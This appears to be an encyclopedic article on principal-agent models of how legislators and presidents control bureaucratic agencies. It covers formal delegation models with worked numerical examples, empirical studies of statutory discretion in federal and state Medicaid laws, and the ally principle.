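# Principal-agent theories of political control over bureaucracy

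## What it means for elected officials to control an agency

Principal-agent theories of political control are models that political scientists and economists use to study how elected politicians direct the unelected officials who carry out policy. In these models, politicians hold the legal authority, but officials hold most of the relevant knowledge. Most of the research concerns the U.S. federal government, although this imbalance arises wherever a government employs specialists.

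Drug regulation is a typical case. Members of Congress want new medicines to be safe and to be available soon. Few members could judge from a clinical trial report whether a rise in liver enzymes among forty patients is a sign of harm or due to chance. So Congress has barred companies from selling a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and has left the judgement to the agency's physicians and statisticians. If those reviewers are more cautious than Congress, perhaps because the public blames them for harmful drugs but seldom for late ones, they may ask for another trial. A senator who is told that the evidence was too weak cannot easily check whether it was.

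A legislature can vote for air that does not damage people's lungs, but somebody has to decide how many micrograms of soot per cubic metre that allows, and then which factories to inspect.

### The vocabulary

Here, Congress is the principal, which delegates a task and wants it done its way, and the FDA is the agent, which is given the task. The word "agent" doesn't imply loyalty to the principal. In *Principal Agent Models of Legal Institutions*, the political scientist Sean Gailmard (2013) defined an agent as someone whose action affects the principal's welfare, and a principal as someone who can change which actions the agent prefers.

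Bias is the distance between the policies the agent and the principal would want if they had the same facts. If a senator and an FDA reviewer disagree about a drug only because the reviewer has read the trial data, there is no bias between them, and the senator should be glad to leave the decision to the reviewer. Control is difficult when the agent is biased and also has an information monopoly, meaning that only the agent knows the facts needed to judge its work. If the reviewer is biased in this situation, the senator cannot tell a justified delay from an overcautious one.

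Discretion is the range of decisions the agent may take without the principal's approval. When an agency has discretion and a bias, policy can move away from what the enacting politicians wanted, which is called bureaucratic drift. Some authors use a separate term, slack or shirking, for officials working less hard than the politicians would like. Policy can also move because later politicians have different goals from those who passed the law, which political scientists call coalitional drift.

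Politicians can act against drift before or after the agency decides. Ex ante control is what they set beforehand, through the wording of the statute, the procedures the agency must follow and the choice of who runs it. Ex post control means hearings, budget cuts and other sanctions afterwards. Postell (2019) pointed out in *The Legislative Politics of Legislative Delegation* that the weakness of relying on ex post control alone is that it comes only after the agency has decided and takes time and staff that members of Congress would rather use elsewhere.

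### Hidden information and hidden action

Two ideas that economists took from the study of insurance also apply to agencies. Adverse selection, or hidden information, arises when an insurer does not know which applicants are already ill. Moral hazard, or hidden action, arises when it cannot watch how carefully its customers drive.

With hidden information, the agent knows something about the world that the principal needs to know to choose well. An example of Gailmard's can be adapted to drug testing. Suppose the right length of safety testing for a new drug is one, two, three, four or five years, and Congress knows only that each is equally likely. The agency learns the right length but always wants one year more than that. Congress loses one unit for each year that testing runs over or under the right length.

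If Congress writes a fixed length into the statute, its best choice is three years. It will then be wrong by two, one, zero, one or two years, which averages 1.2. If it delegates, it will be wrong by one year every time. So Congress does slightly better by delegating, even though the agency never does what Congress would have done with the same knowledge. If the agency wanted two extra years, delegating would make Congress wrong by two years every time, and it should write the three-year rule instead.

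Hidden action arises when the principal cannot observe what the agent does. Suppose a legislature pays an agency to inspect factories and can measure air quality but not the thoroughness of the inspections. The air may be clean because the inspectors were diligent, because the year was windy, or because a recession shut half the plants. The economist Stephen Ross gave this problem its general form in *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973). The agent chooses an act *a*, and chance determines the state of the world *θ*. Together they produce a payoff *w(a, θ)*, and the principal pays the agent a fee *f* that depends on the payoff. The agent chooses the act that maximizes its expected utility from the fee. The principal anticipates this and chooses the fee schedule that maximizes its own expected utility from what remains, *w − f*.

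Ross made the fee depend on the payoff rather than the act, because a principal who could base the fee on the act could use it to force the act it wanted. Ross noted that watching the agent might be possible but not worth the cost. The fee therefore has to both motivate the agent and share out the risk, and in general it cannot do both perfectly. For example, an official whose reward depended entirely on air quality would lose out in a windless summer, despite having no control over the weather. Fees are an even weaker tool in government, since civil servants' salaries vary little with results, and politicians have to use budgets, promotions and dismissals instead.

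Seeing the action does not always solve the problem either. In another of Gailmard's examples, the public watches a politician divide a budget between public services and private benefits, and its only sanction is to replace the politician with someone identical. Suppose the budget is 100 a year, and the politician values each year's money at nine-tenths of the previous year's. Taking everything yields 100 once, followed by removal. Keeping 10 a year and staying in office forever is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on, which also adds up to 100. The public can therefore insist on 90 of services, but if it insists on 95, the politician will take the whole budget and accept removal. The 10 that the politician keeps is the agency loss, which arises because the public's sanction is limited. For this reason Gailmard preferred the term "uncontrollable actions" to moral hazard. The same arithmetic applies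 to an agency head whom politicians can fire but not command.

### From Weber to the economics of agency

The worry that officials know more than their political masters is much older than principal-agent models. In *Bureaucracy*, an essay published after his death in 1920, the German sociologist Max Weber wrote that the political master, whether a parliament, an elected president or a king, always stands toward the trained official as "a dilettante facing the expert". When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees abolishing serfdom, officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Weber added that officials protect their advantage by secrecy and prefer a parliament that knows little.

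Weber was less fatalistic than later summaries suggest. In the same essay, he describes rulers who used councils so that experts would keep one another in check, and he says that private business interests know their own field better than the bureaucracy does. Modern theorists have drawn heavily on both observations, especially the idea that people outside an agency can inform on it.

The tools for analysing the problem came from economics in the 1970s. Ross, an economist, and Barry Mitnick, a doctoral student in political science, each proposed a general theory of agency while at the University of Pennsylvania. Mitnick (2006), in *Origin of the Theory of Agency*, described the two efforts as independent. He has an interest in the credit, but the sociologist Susan Shapiro reached the same view in a 2005 review. Ross asked what contract would best motivate an agent, while Mitnick asked why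 institutions grow up around agents who never behave perfectly. Mitnick answered that securing perfect behaviour takes more resources than it is worth, so a principal may rationally tolerate some disobedience. In 1976 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling published a widely cited application to the business firm, with shareholders as principals and managers as agents.

Political scientists were slow to adopt the principal-agent approach. Journal reviewers told Mitnick that they had never seen anything like it, and that it therefore could not be political science. By Mitnick's account, the approach entered the discipline in a major way only when Terry Moe's *The New Economics of Organization* (1984) surveyed economists' work on contracts and hierarchy and considered what it could offer the study of public bureaucracy.

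But government agencies differ from firms in several ways. The legal scholar Daniel Rodriguez (1994), in *The Positive Political Dimensions of Regulatory Reform*, objected that people create firms to succeed, whereas an agency comes out of a political compromise in which some of the bargainers may have wanted it to be weak. An agency also has several masters. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to consider the president, important members of Congress and environmental groups as well as disobedient subordinates. Perfect obedience to Congress may provoke the president to intervene. Moe (2006), in *Political Control and the Power of the Agent*, added that public employees vote and organize. A firm's employees do not usually elect its board, but Moe found that teachers and their unions were active and influential in choosing the authorities that are supposed to govern them.

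By the 1990s, some scholars held, with Weber, that delegating to experts means giving up power, while others held that Congress has ample means to keep agencies in line. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, argued that both camps had assumed their answer. Delegation becomes abdication, they reasoned, when legislators can still reward and punish an agency but know too little to tell which it deserves. Legislators can learn by watching the agency themselves, by asking it to report, or by listening to an informed third party. Watching takes time and effort that delegation was meant to save. The agency may hold back what it knows, and the third party may lie for its own reasons. For Lupia and McCubbins, the practical question was therefore whether legislators can give their informants reason to tell the truth.

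### The American bodies involved

Congress does most of its detailed work in the committees and subcommittees of its two chambers, the House of Representatives and the Senate. Each committee oversees the agencies in a particular field, such as energy or banking. Its members hold hearings, demand documents and draft the statutes that give agencies their powers. Separate appropriations committees draft the yearly spending bills. A committee cannot by itself order an agency to do anything. A new law needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. These requirements protect agencies, because a policy that one chamber dislikes may still survive.

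The president nominates agency heads, subject to Senate confirmation, and can dismiss the heads of ordinary executive agencies such as the EPA. A small number of political appointees supervise career civil servants, who stay when a new president takes office. The president's budget office, the Office of Management and Budget, assembles the annual spending request to Congress and reviews important draft regulations before agencies issue them.

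The president has less control over independent commissions. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, each have several commissioners with fixed, staggered terms. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to restrict the president's power to dismiss such commissioners. Postell observed that this gives Congress a reason to prefer commissions when it distrusts the president. Most of the classic studies cover years in which commissioners had that protection.

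The Government Accountability Office works for Congress. Its staff audit programmes and investigate agencies, often at a committee's request, and publish what they find. They can recommend changes but cannot impose them.

Courts become involved when somebody sues. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency making a regulation must normally publish a proposal, invite comments and explain its final decision. A company or campaign group affected by the rule can then ask a federal court to strike it down as arbitrary or as beyond the agency's legal powers. Judges can send a rule back to the agency, but they generally do not write the replacement themselves.

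### Control, influence and agreement

An agency may do what Congress wants without being under its control. Suppose a committee wants a pollution limit of 40 units, and the agency sets the limit at 40. The agency may have obeyed, or its scientists may have chosen 40 anyway. An observer can tell which only when the committee's wishes change. Say an election brings in new members who want 60, while the scientific evidence stays the same. If the agency moves to 60, the committee has control, because policy followed a change in the principal's wishes. If the agency moves to 45, the committee has influence but not control. If the agency stays at 40, it had only agreed with the earlier committee.

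Even this test can mislead, because the election that changed the committee may also have brought in a new president, who appointed an agency head who happens to favour 60. The agency's policy would then match the committee's wishes even if the agency ignored the committee. The evidence must also stay fixed, because a principal that delegates to experts wants policy to respond to new facts. If new studies found harm at 30 units, an agency that stayed at 40 would be failing a committee that cares about health.

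Whether elected officials control an agency also depends on which officials' wishes count. The politicians who create an agency may deliberately shield it from their successors. If such an agency followed every new committee, it would be responding to the current Congress against the wishes of the Congress that wrote the law.

Elected officials may control an agency without taking any visible action, because an agency that expects punishment may comply before anyone holds a hearing. Congressional dominance theory, which claims that committees control agencies largely through such latent threats, depends on this possibility. But a committee whose members had lost interest would also be inactive. A theory flexible enough to fit both cases is hard to refute, and Gailmard asked students whether there is any pattern that some principal-agent model cannot explain.

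### The kinds of evidence

A formal model can show that a method of control would work if the model's assumptions held. Finding out whether politicians use the method, and whether it works for them, requires observation.

Agencies' own records are the most common source of evidence. Researchers count inspections, lawsuits or penalties month by month and look for a change after a new appointment, a budget cut or a hostile hearing. A sharp change soon after the event is good evidence that the agency responded to something, but weaker evidence of which principal it responded to, because the views of presidents, committees and the public often shift together.

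Personnel data record who holds which post, for how long and with what background. Researchers can use them to find out where presidents place their allies and whether the programmes those allies manage perform worse than others, but can seldom tell from them what policy a different appointee would have made.

Fights over money are useful to study because both sides state their wishes in public, which makes it easy to rule out that they already agreed. But such fights are not typical. They usually happen after quieter methods of control have failed, so studying them alone would make control look rarer than it is.

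Surveys can measure things that official records don't contain, such as how much legislators know about an agency or whom civil servants believe they answer to, but the answers are respondents' perceptions. In an experiment, researchers randomly choose which legislators receive a piece of information, then compare what the two groups do. Experiments give the clearest evidence of cause and effect, but usually for one small decision at a time.

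## Models of delegation: the agency's expertise against its bias

In the textbook chapter *Delegation*, Gehlbach (2013) describes choices like the one in the drug-testing example as a trade-off between the agency's expertise and the risk of bureaucratic drift. The standard model replaces the five possible testing periods with a continuous range, which makes it easier to study the options between a fixed rule and full discretion.

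### The standard model

Suppose a legislature wants to limit soot in proportion to its harm, but only the agency knows how harmful soot is. The harm, *x*, is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the strictness of the limit is measured on the same scale. The legislature wants the strictness to equal *x*, and the agency wants it to equal *x + b*, where *b* is the agency's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the policy and the one it wanted, so an error of 0.4 is four times as bad as an error of 0.2. Unlike in Ross's model, the legislature cannot pay the agency for results.

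Suppose *b* is 0.2. If the legislature decides alone, its best choice is the middle of the range, 0.5, and its expected loss is the variance of *x*, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. If it gives the agency full discretion, the policy is always too strict by 0.2, and the loss is 0.2², or 0.040. Delegating therefore cuts the loss by about half. In general, the loss under full discretion is *b*², so delegating is better than deciding alone only when *b*² is below 1/12, or *b* is below about 0.289.

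### Asking for advice instead

The legislature could also ask the agency what it knows and keep the decision for itself, but a biased agency has a reason to exaggerate. If the legislature believed exact reports, an agency that saw harm of 0.3 would report 0.5. If the legislature subtracted 0.2 to correct for this, the agency would add 0.4 instead. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that only vague reports can be credible in this situation. In equilibrium, the adviser in effect reveals only which of several intervals the fact lies in.

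With a bias of 0.2, there can be at most two intervals. With two, the agency reports "low" when the harm is below some cut-off *t* and "high" when it is above. The legislature then sets policy at the midpoint of the reported interval, which is *t*/2 after "low" and (1 + *t*)/2 after "high". The agency will report honestly on both sides of the cut-off only if it is indifferent between these two policies when the harm is exactly *t*. Its preferred policy at that point, *t* + 0.2, must therefore lie halfway between them, so *t* + 0.2 = (1 + 2*t*)/4 and *t* = 0.1.

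The agency thus says "low" only when the harm is below 0.1. The legislature sets a policy of 0.05 if it hears "low" and 0.55 otherwise. Nine times out of ten, the legislature learns only that the harm exceeds 0.1, and its expected loss is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12, or 0.061. A smaller bias allows more intervals, with three possible once *b* is below 1/12. When *b* is 0.25 or more, the agency's advice carries no information.

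So the legislature in this example does better to delegate the decision, with a loss of 0.040, than to ask for advice, with a loss of 0.061. The economist Wouter Dessein's 2002 article, *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, is the usual source for the general claim that, as *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* puts it, delegation dominates whenever informative advice is possible. In the uniform model, two-interval advice gives the legislature a loss of *b*² + 1/48, which is always 1/48 more than the loss from delegation. A free agency shifts every policy upwards by the same amount, but its policy still follows the facts closely, whereas a vague report omits most of them. Dessein also found that a principal who keeps a veto over the agent's choice is usually worse off, unless the two sides are very far apart.

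In some models, however, advice serves the politician better than delegation. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who hears from a junior official through a senior one with the opposite bias. The senior official blurs the junior's reports, which reduces the junior's incentive to exaggerate and makes advice better for the minister over some range of biases. Deimen and Szalay (2017) found in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* that advice can also be better when the expert chooses what to learn.

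Dessein's result also depends on the legislature not overriding the agency's decision afterwards. When the agency sets a policy of 0.5, the legislature can infer that the harm is 0.3, and it will be tempted to cut the policy to 0.3. An agency that expected this would treat its decision as only a message, and the loss would rise back to 0.061. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, note that delegation is equivalent to an advice game in which the listener commits beforehand to a response to every message. In Washington, the difficulty of passing a new law provides some of that commitment.

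### Capping the agency's discretion

A legislature can do better still by letting the agency choose any policy up to a cap, *c*. The agency then picks *x* + 0.2 when the cap allows it, and *c* otherwise. The cap changes the policy only when the harm is above *c* − *b*. The legislature's best single policy for those cases is their average harm, which is halfway between *c* − *b* and 1. The best cap equals that average, so *c* = (*c* − *b* + 1)/2, which gives *c* = 1 − *b*, or 0.8.

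Under this cap the agency sets its preferred policy whenever the harm is below 0.6, and the loss is 0.04 each time. In the remaining 40 per cent of cases the policy is 0.8, and the average loss is 0.4²/12, or 0.013. The expected loss is therefore 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.013, or 0.029. The economist Bengt Holmström introduced this model of limited discretion. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano proved in 1991 that no other mechanism does better for the principal than the best set of permitted decisions.

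The same formulas give the legislature's expected loss at other levels of bias:

| Bias | Decides alone | Takes advice | Gives a free hand | Caps at 1 − *b* | Share of cases in which the capped agency is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 | 20% |
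| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0% |

The first of the model's two main predictions, shown in the last column, is that legislatures give less discretion to more biased agencies. Delegation is worthwhile up to a bias of 0.5 with a cap, but only up to 0.289 when the agency has full discretion.

The other prediction is that legislatures give more discretion when they are more uncertain. Suppose the harm could lie anywhere from 0 to 2, with the bias still at 0.2. The legislature's expected loss from deciding alone is now 0.333, four times as large as before, while its expected loss from giving the agency full discretion is still 0.040. The best cap is 1.8, which leaves the agency free to choose in 80 per cent of cases instead of 60.

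Caps are common in practice, as spending limits, price caps and tariff ceilings, but they can be the wrong tool under a different distribution of harm. *Random Cap* (Jia 2026) gives an example. In the terms used here, the bias is 0.1 and the harm is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability. If the legislature permits only those two policies, the agency picks the right one each time. When the harm is 0.4, the agency would prefer 0.5, but 0.4 is closer to that than 0.9 is. Under any cap high enough to allow 0.9, the agency would choose 0.5 when the harm is 0.4. Anesi and Seidmann found the same logic in their model with a finite number of equally likely facts. They compared it to a judge's instruction that jurors may not settle on a lesser charge as a compromise.

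In that finite model, a small increase in bias usually leaves the number of permitted decisions unchanged, but a large enough increase reduces it. The prediction about uncertainty holds less generally, since Anesi and Seidmann constructed a case with three unequally likely facts in which greater risk lowers the value of delegating.

A legislature may not know how likely each fact is. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who wants only to minimize its worst possible loss. A cap does not reduce that loss, because the harm may turn out to be low, where the cap does not constrain the agency and the loss is still *b*², the square of the agency's bias. For any bias up to 0.5, no fixed limit guarantees a smaller loss than leaving the agency free. The principal can do better only by drawing the limits at random, which at a bias of 0.2 lowers the worst-case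 loss slightly, from 0.0400 to 0.0393.

Legislatures also delegate many decisions at once, which can help them. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) models an agency that decides two matters and is biased upwards by the same amount on both. In the uniform example, separate caps leave the agency no discretion once the bias reaches 0.5. But the legislature can fix the total of the two decisions and let the agency divide it, because the agency has no reason to distort the split. In the same example, this halves the legislature's loss compared with deciding both matters itself, however large the bias. A fixed budget that an agency may divide among its programmes works in much the same way, provided the agency doesn't favour some programmes over others.

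### Formal and real authority

All of these models assume that whoever has the right to decide also makes the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a principal and an agent each try to find out which of several projects are worthwhile. If the principal succeeds, it picks its own favourite. Otherwise it approves whatever the agent proposes, because it might do worse by choosing for itself and because their interests overlap to some extent.

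Suppose a committee has formal authority and learns enough to judge for itself 30 per cent of the time, while the agency learns enough 80 per cent of the time. If the two are independent, the agency's proposal goes through in 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 per cent, of cases, even though the committee could overrule it in all of them. A busier committee would learn less, and the agency's share would rise. Aghion and Tirole list urgency and divided supervision among the other conditions that shift real authority to the agent. They also argue that a principal may gain from this shift, since an agent who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate.

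### Discretion in federal laws

The two predictions concern how much discretion legislators grant, which researchers can look for in the text of laws. Some statutes leave the agency almost none, as when Congress raised Social Security benefits by exactly 11 per cent in 1973. Others leave a great deal, such as the 1970 Clean Air Act, which required factories to use the "best available control technology" and let the EPA decide what was best. Both examples come from *Delegating Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran 1999), a study of 257 major federal laws from 1947 to 1992.

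The political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran explained their scoring method and summarized their results in a law review article, *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, the same year. They used the summary of each law in *Congressional Quarterly*, a news publication on Congress, to calculate the share of the law's major provisions that gave the executive some discretion. They then reduced this share according to how many of fourteen kinds of constraint the law contained, such as spending limits, reporting duties and public hearings. For example, a law that delegates in 20 of its 40 major provisions starts at 0.5. If it contains seven of the fourteen kinds of constraint, its score falls by half to 0.25.

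The average score was 0.18. Twenty-five laws delegated nothing, and most of these dealt with taxes, Social Security or the minimum wage. The 1981 tax cut had eighty major provisions and left no discretion in any of them. Only nine laws scored above 0.5, many of them in health, defence and the environment.

Epstein and O'Halloran tested the prediction about bias by comparing divided government, when the president's party lacks a majority in at least one chamber, with unified government. They reasoned that agencies lean towards the president, who appoints their heads, so an opposition Congress should trust them less. Divided government lowered the score by 0.04 after they adjusted for the type of policy and the committee involved. This is about a fifth of the average score of 0.18, although they call it a 4 per cent decrease.

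They measured uncertainty by the number of hearings that the committee behind each law usually held, assuming that committees with more complex subjects hold more hearings. An increase of one standard deviation, about 24 hearings per Congress, was associated with roughly 0.02 more discretion. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of divided and unified government, because committees also hold hearings on subjects that are controversial but not complex.

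Both estimates treat the laws as separate observations, although they come from only 23 Congresses and party control changed far fewer times. Discretion was high in the 1960s, mostly under unified government, and low in the 1980s under divided government, but much else changed in between. Congress also delegated more than the pattern predicts during the early part of Richard Nixon's presidency, when government was divided, and less throughout Jimmy Carter's, when it was unified.

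Congress also has reasons to delegate that the standard model omits. In 1988 it set up a commission to choose which military bases to close. Defence planning requires expertise, but members also knew they could not agree on whose districts should lose jobs. In 1990, when a committee tried to close a naval port on Staten Island, the local representative, Susan Molinari, saved it by warning colleagues that their bases could be next. The 1988 law let Congress reject the commission's list only as a whole, and 86 bases closed.

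### The detail of state Medicaid laws

The fifty states offer more variety in one year than Congress does in decades. Huber, Shipan and Pfahler (2001), in *Legislatures and Statutory Control of Bureaucracy*, compared state laws on Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes that states run under federal guidelines. They counted the new words on Medicaid care that 48 states enacted in 1995 and 1996, and took longer laws as a sign of less discretion for agencies. An Alaska bill of about 600 words required the health department to design at least two trial projects in managed care. A Massachusetts bill with the same purpose had more than 3,000 words on who should enrol, how to notify them and where to put the clinics.

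Huber and colleagues expected long laws where the governor faced a legislature controlled by the other party, but only if legislators had the time and skill to write them. They measured that capacity by legislators' pay. In the 38 states outside the South, a legislature united against the governor wrote more words than one under unified government only if its members earned more than $11,046 a year. Legislatures that could veto agency rules, and so had another way to stop an agency, wrote about 25,500 fewer words. At a salary of $30,000, the estimates imply that an opposition legislature would write about 43,000 extra words without such a veto and 17,000 with one.

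If only one chamber opposed the governor, the threshold was $39,254, which just six states exceeded. The likely reason is that the governor's allies in the other chamber resisted limiting the agency's discretion. Huber and Shipan then studied Michigan, where the number of people eligible for Medicaid had grown by nearly 25 per cent in four years. They concluded that the case confirmed the importance of divided government.

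The study found no support for the theory in the southern states taken separately. A weaker effect was expected there, since southern Democrats were conservative and a Republican governor disagreed with them less. This explanation is reasonable, but the main result then rests on 38 states. If legislators give more discretion to more expert agencies, and if pay reflects expertise, states with better-paid health officials should also have written shorter laws, but they did not.

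A word count can also rise because a legislature is changing more policy, whether or not it distrusts the agency. Huber and colleagues adjusted for Medicaid spending and for recent changes in party control, and their results held. They could not code the content of the text, which ran to more than 1.1 million words. Epstein and O'Halloran did code content, but their score gives a trivial power the same weight as a sweeping one.

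Both studies measure the wording of statutes, which fits the predictions about discretion fairly well. Neither measures what agencies did afterwards, so the results do not show whether Alaska's health department used its freedom as legislators hoped or whether the one in Massachusetts followed its instructions. Nor does a detailed statute prove that legislators made the decisions in it. If agency staff drafted the details and the committee approved them unread, the law would be counted as giving the agency little discretion even though the agency had held the real authority.

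## The ally principle and the conditions under which it fails

The ally principle is the prediction that a principal delegates to the available agent whose preferences are closest to its own, and gives closer agents more discretion. Politicians can often choose the agent as well as how much discretion to give it. Congress decides which agency will run a programme, and the president decides whom to nominate as its head. Epstein and O'Halloran, like Huber and colleagues, studied how much discretion legislators give to agencies whose preferences they have to take as given.

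The ally principle predicts that a legislature will prefer an agency whose policy preferences are close to its own, and will give such an agency more discretion. The first prediction can hold when the second fails. The political scientists John Huber and Nolan McCarty modelled agencies with little capacity to carry out policy. As Jo (2010) points out in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, the legislature in their model prefers a close agency but gives a distant one more discretion.

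### Closeness in the standard model

In the soot example, an agency with a bias of 0.1 and full discretion always sets the limit 0.1 too strict, and one with a bias of 0.2 always sets it 0.2 too strict. The legislature is better off with the closer agency whatever the harm turns out to be, so it can choose between them without knowing how likely each level of harm is or how much worse a large error is than a small one. Capping both agencies narrows the gap between them, but the closer agency is still better, with an expected loss of 0.009 compared with 0.029 for the other.

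This reasoning assumes that both agencies learn the harm exactly and can achieve whatever they aim for. Suppose instead that the closer agency, with a bias of 0.1, learns only whether the harm is above or below one half. If that agency has full discretion, the legislature loses 0.010 from its bias and 0.021 from its ignorance, 0.031 in total. The legislature does better with a fully informed agency with a bias of 0.15, which leads to a loss of only 0.023. Bendor, Glazer and Hammond (2000) surveyed models of this kind in *Theories of Delegation in Political Science*. According to Jo, they found that the principle holds when agents are fully informed but can fail when agents differ in capacity.

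Many scholars had assumed that legislatures delegate because they are risk-averse and want experts to remove uncertainty. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, showed that surprisingly few results in the literature depend on risk aversion. In the soot example, a legislature with squared losses prefers a free agency to deciding alone when the bias is below 0.289. The threshold falls to 0.25 if the legislature's loss is simply the distance from its ideal policy, and to 0.222 if its loss is the square root of that distance, in which case it would rather gamble on a large error than accept a middling one. Whatever its attitude to risk, an uninformed legislature has a reason to delegate because it usually misses its ideal policy when it decides alone.

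Bendor and Meirowitz found that many more results depend on the assumption that uncertainty is the same for every policy. In the standard model, an agency that learns the harm can hit any target exactly. A real regulator may know from experience how the current limit works but have to guess at the effects of a much stricter one. Its expertise is then less useful the further it wants to move from the current limit.

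### Expertise that officials must acquire

The standard model also assumes that the agency knows the harm without any effort. Suppose instead that learning it takes effort that lowers an official's payoff by 0.10. An unbiased official who minds policy errors as much as the legislature does would gain only 0.083 by learning, so this official stays ignorant and sets the limit at 0.5, and the legislature loses 0.083. A second official has a bias of 0.2 but minds errors twice as much. This official gains 0.167 by learning, so learns the harm, and the legislature loses only 0.040.

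These numbers are illustrative, but the idea comes from Gailmard and Patty's *Slackers and Zealots* (2007). In their model, zealots care about policy and slackers care only about pay and effort. Officials can acquire expertise that is useful mainly in their government job, and then decide whether to stay for a second period, although outside jobs pay more. Slackers never learn and always leave. Zealots may learn and stay if the legislature will reward expertise with more discretion, which only zealots value, and if their jobs are secure enough for them to use it.

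Earlier scholars hoped for "neutral competence", meaning expert officials who carry out whatever policy politicians choose. An expert slacker would fit that description, but Gailmard and Patty proved that no equilibrium of their model contains one. The legislature gets either "politicized competence", in which the experts are all zealots, or clerks who know little and have no discretion.

The legislature in this model cannot credibly promise more discretion than it will later want to give. In the illustration, a cap of 0.8 would reduce the zealot's gain from learning from 0.167 to 0.124. If learning cost 0.13, the zealot would learn only without the cap. But once the zealot had learned, the legislature would be tempted to impose the cap, and a zealot who foresaw this would not learn.

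The argument against choosing an ally assumes that officials who care more about policy also disagree with the legislature. An unbiased official who cared twice as much about errors would also acquire expertise, and the legislature would lose nothing by relying on that official. Gailmard and Patty acknowledge that neutral competence is possible when there is no policy conflict, but they consider this exceptional. All the zealots in their model share the same bias, so the legislature never chooses between more and less biased ones. If it could, it would have good reason to choose the less biased. When the zealots' bias is large enough, the legislature gives up on expertise and grants no discretion.

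Personnel rules can partly substitute for discretion. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) modelled how wages and promotion standards separate slackers from zealots, and found that the right rules depend on whether an official's expertise is valuable in the private sector. In a draft paper on foreign aid, King (2026) found that the decision to delegate affects how much donors and recipients invest in different kinds of information. A principal comparing two agents therefore has to consider both what each knows now and what each would learn once in charge.

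### Central bankers and interest groups

In the standard model, people outside government behave the same way whoever the agent is. Monetary policy is the best-known case where they don't. The economist Kenneth Rogoff argued in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) that a government should appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does.

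Suppose a government wants output to be 2 per cent above its normal level, and only unexpected inflation can raise output. Its loss is the square of inflation plus the square of the shortfall in output. If it sets policy itself, people will expect inflation of 2 per cent, because the government would gain by surprising them if they expected less. Output stays at its normal level, and the loss is 4 + 4, or 8. A banker who gives output half as much weight has less reason to surprise people, so inflation is only 1 per cent and the government's loss is 1 + 4, or 5.

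A central banker who cared only about inflation would reduce the government's loss to 4 without shocks, but would do nothing about recessions. If random shocks to output have a standard deviation of 2 per cent, the government's expected loss is 10 with a banker who shares its views, 7.2 with one who gives output half as much weight, and 8 with one who ignores output. Of these three, the best choice is therefore the banker who cares less about output than the government does but still gives it some weight. An ally would be best if the government could bind itself to low inflation in some other way.

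Interest groups create a similar reason to appoint someone more extreme. Anthony Bertelli and Sven Feldmann argued in *Strategic Appointments* (2007) that a president should allow for the pressure that organized interests will put on an appointee. Suppose an industry wants soot limits 0.6 weaker than the president does, and its lobbying moves policy a quarter of the way from the appointee's position to its own. An appointee who agrees with the president will set a limit 0.15 too weak. An appointee who wants limits 0.2 stricter than the president does will set the limit the president wants.

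Lobbyists also supply evidence, and the agent's bias affects how good that evidence is. Tai (2013), in *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, used drug approval as an example. Suppose a drug is equally likely to work or not, and Congress values approving a good drug at 1, rejecting a bad one at 1.5, and any mistake at 0. With no evidence, Congress would reject every drug, for an expected value of 0.75. It would act on a trial only if the result was at least 60 per cent likely to be right. A company that had to satisfy only Congress might run a trial exactly that accurate. Congress's expected value would then be 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75, the same as with no evidence.

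Now suppose that the FDA decides and values rejecting a bad drug at 4. It will act only on a trial that is at least 80 per cent accurate. If the company still finds the trial worthwhile, Congress's expected payoff is 1.00. This arrangement works only if the company cannot appeal to Congress directly. An agency that demands too much may also lead the company to give up research. Tai also argued that where companies might win over the agency's officials, stricter ethics rules may protect Congress better than forcing the agency to publish what it knows.

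### Agency heads and career staff

An appointee has to work through civil servants whom the president did not choose. Jo showed that adding a single subordinate to the basic model is enough to make the ally principle fail, although Bendor and colleagues had called adding more principals or agents "excess baggage". In Jo's basic model, the subordinate drafts a policy, and the agency head either accepts it or pays a fixed cost to replace it.

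Suppose the career staff want soot limits 0.4 weaker than the president does, and the head considers overruling them as bad as a limit 0.2 away from the one the head wants. If the head agrees with the president, the staff will draft a limit 0.2 weaker than the president wants, which the head will just tolerate. If the head wants limits 0.2 stricter than the president does, the staff will have to draft exactly what the president wants. Jo calls this overshooting.

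Jo gives an example of an agency that can't be treated as one agent with views somewhere between those of its head and its staff, because no single set of preferences fits its choices. Suppose the staff's ideal policy is 0, the head's is 0.4, and overruling the staff is as bad for the head as a policy 0.37 away from the head's ideal. Between 0 and 0.2, the agency will choose 0, because the head would gain too little by overruling the staff. For the same reason, it will choose 0.2 over 0.4. But between 0 and 0.4 it will choose 0.4, because the head now gains enough to step in.

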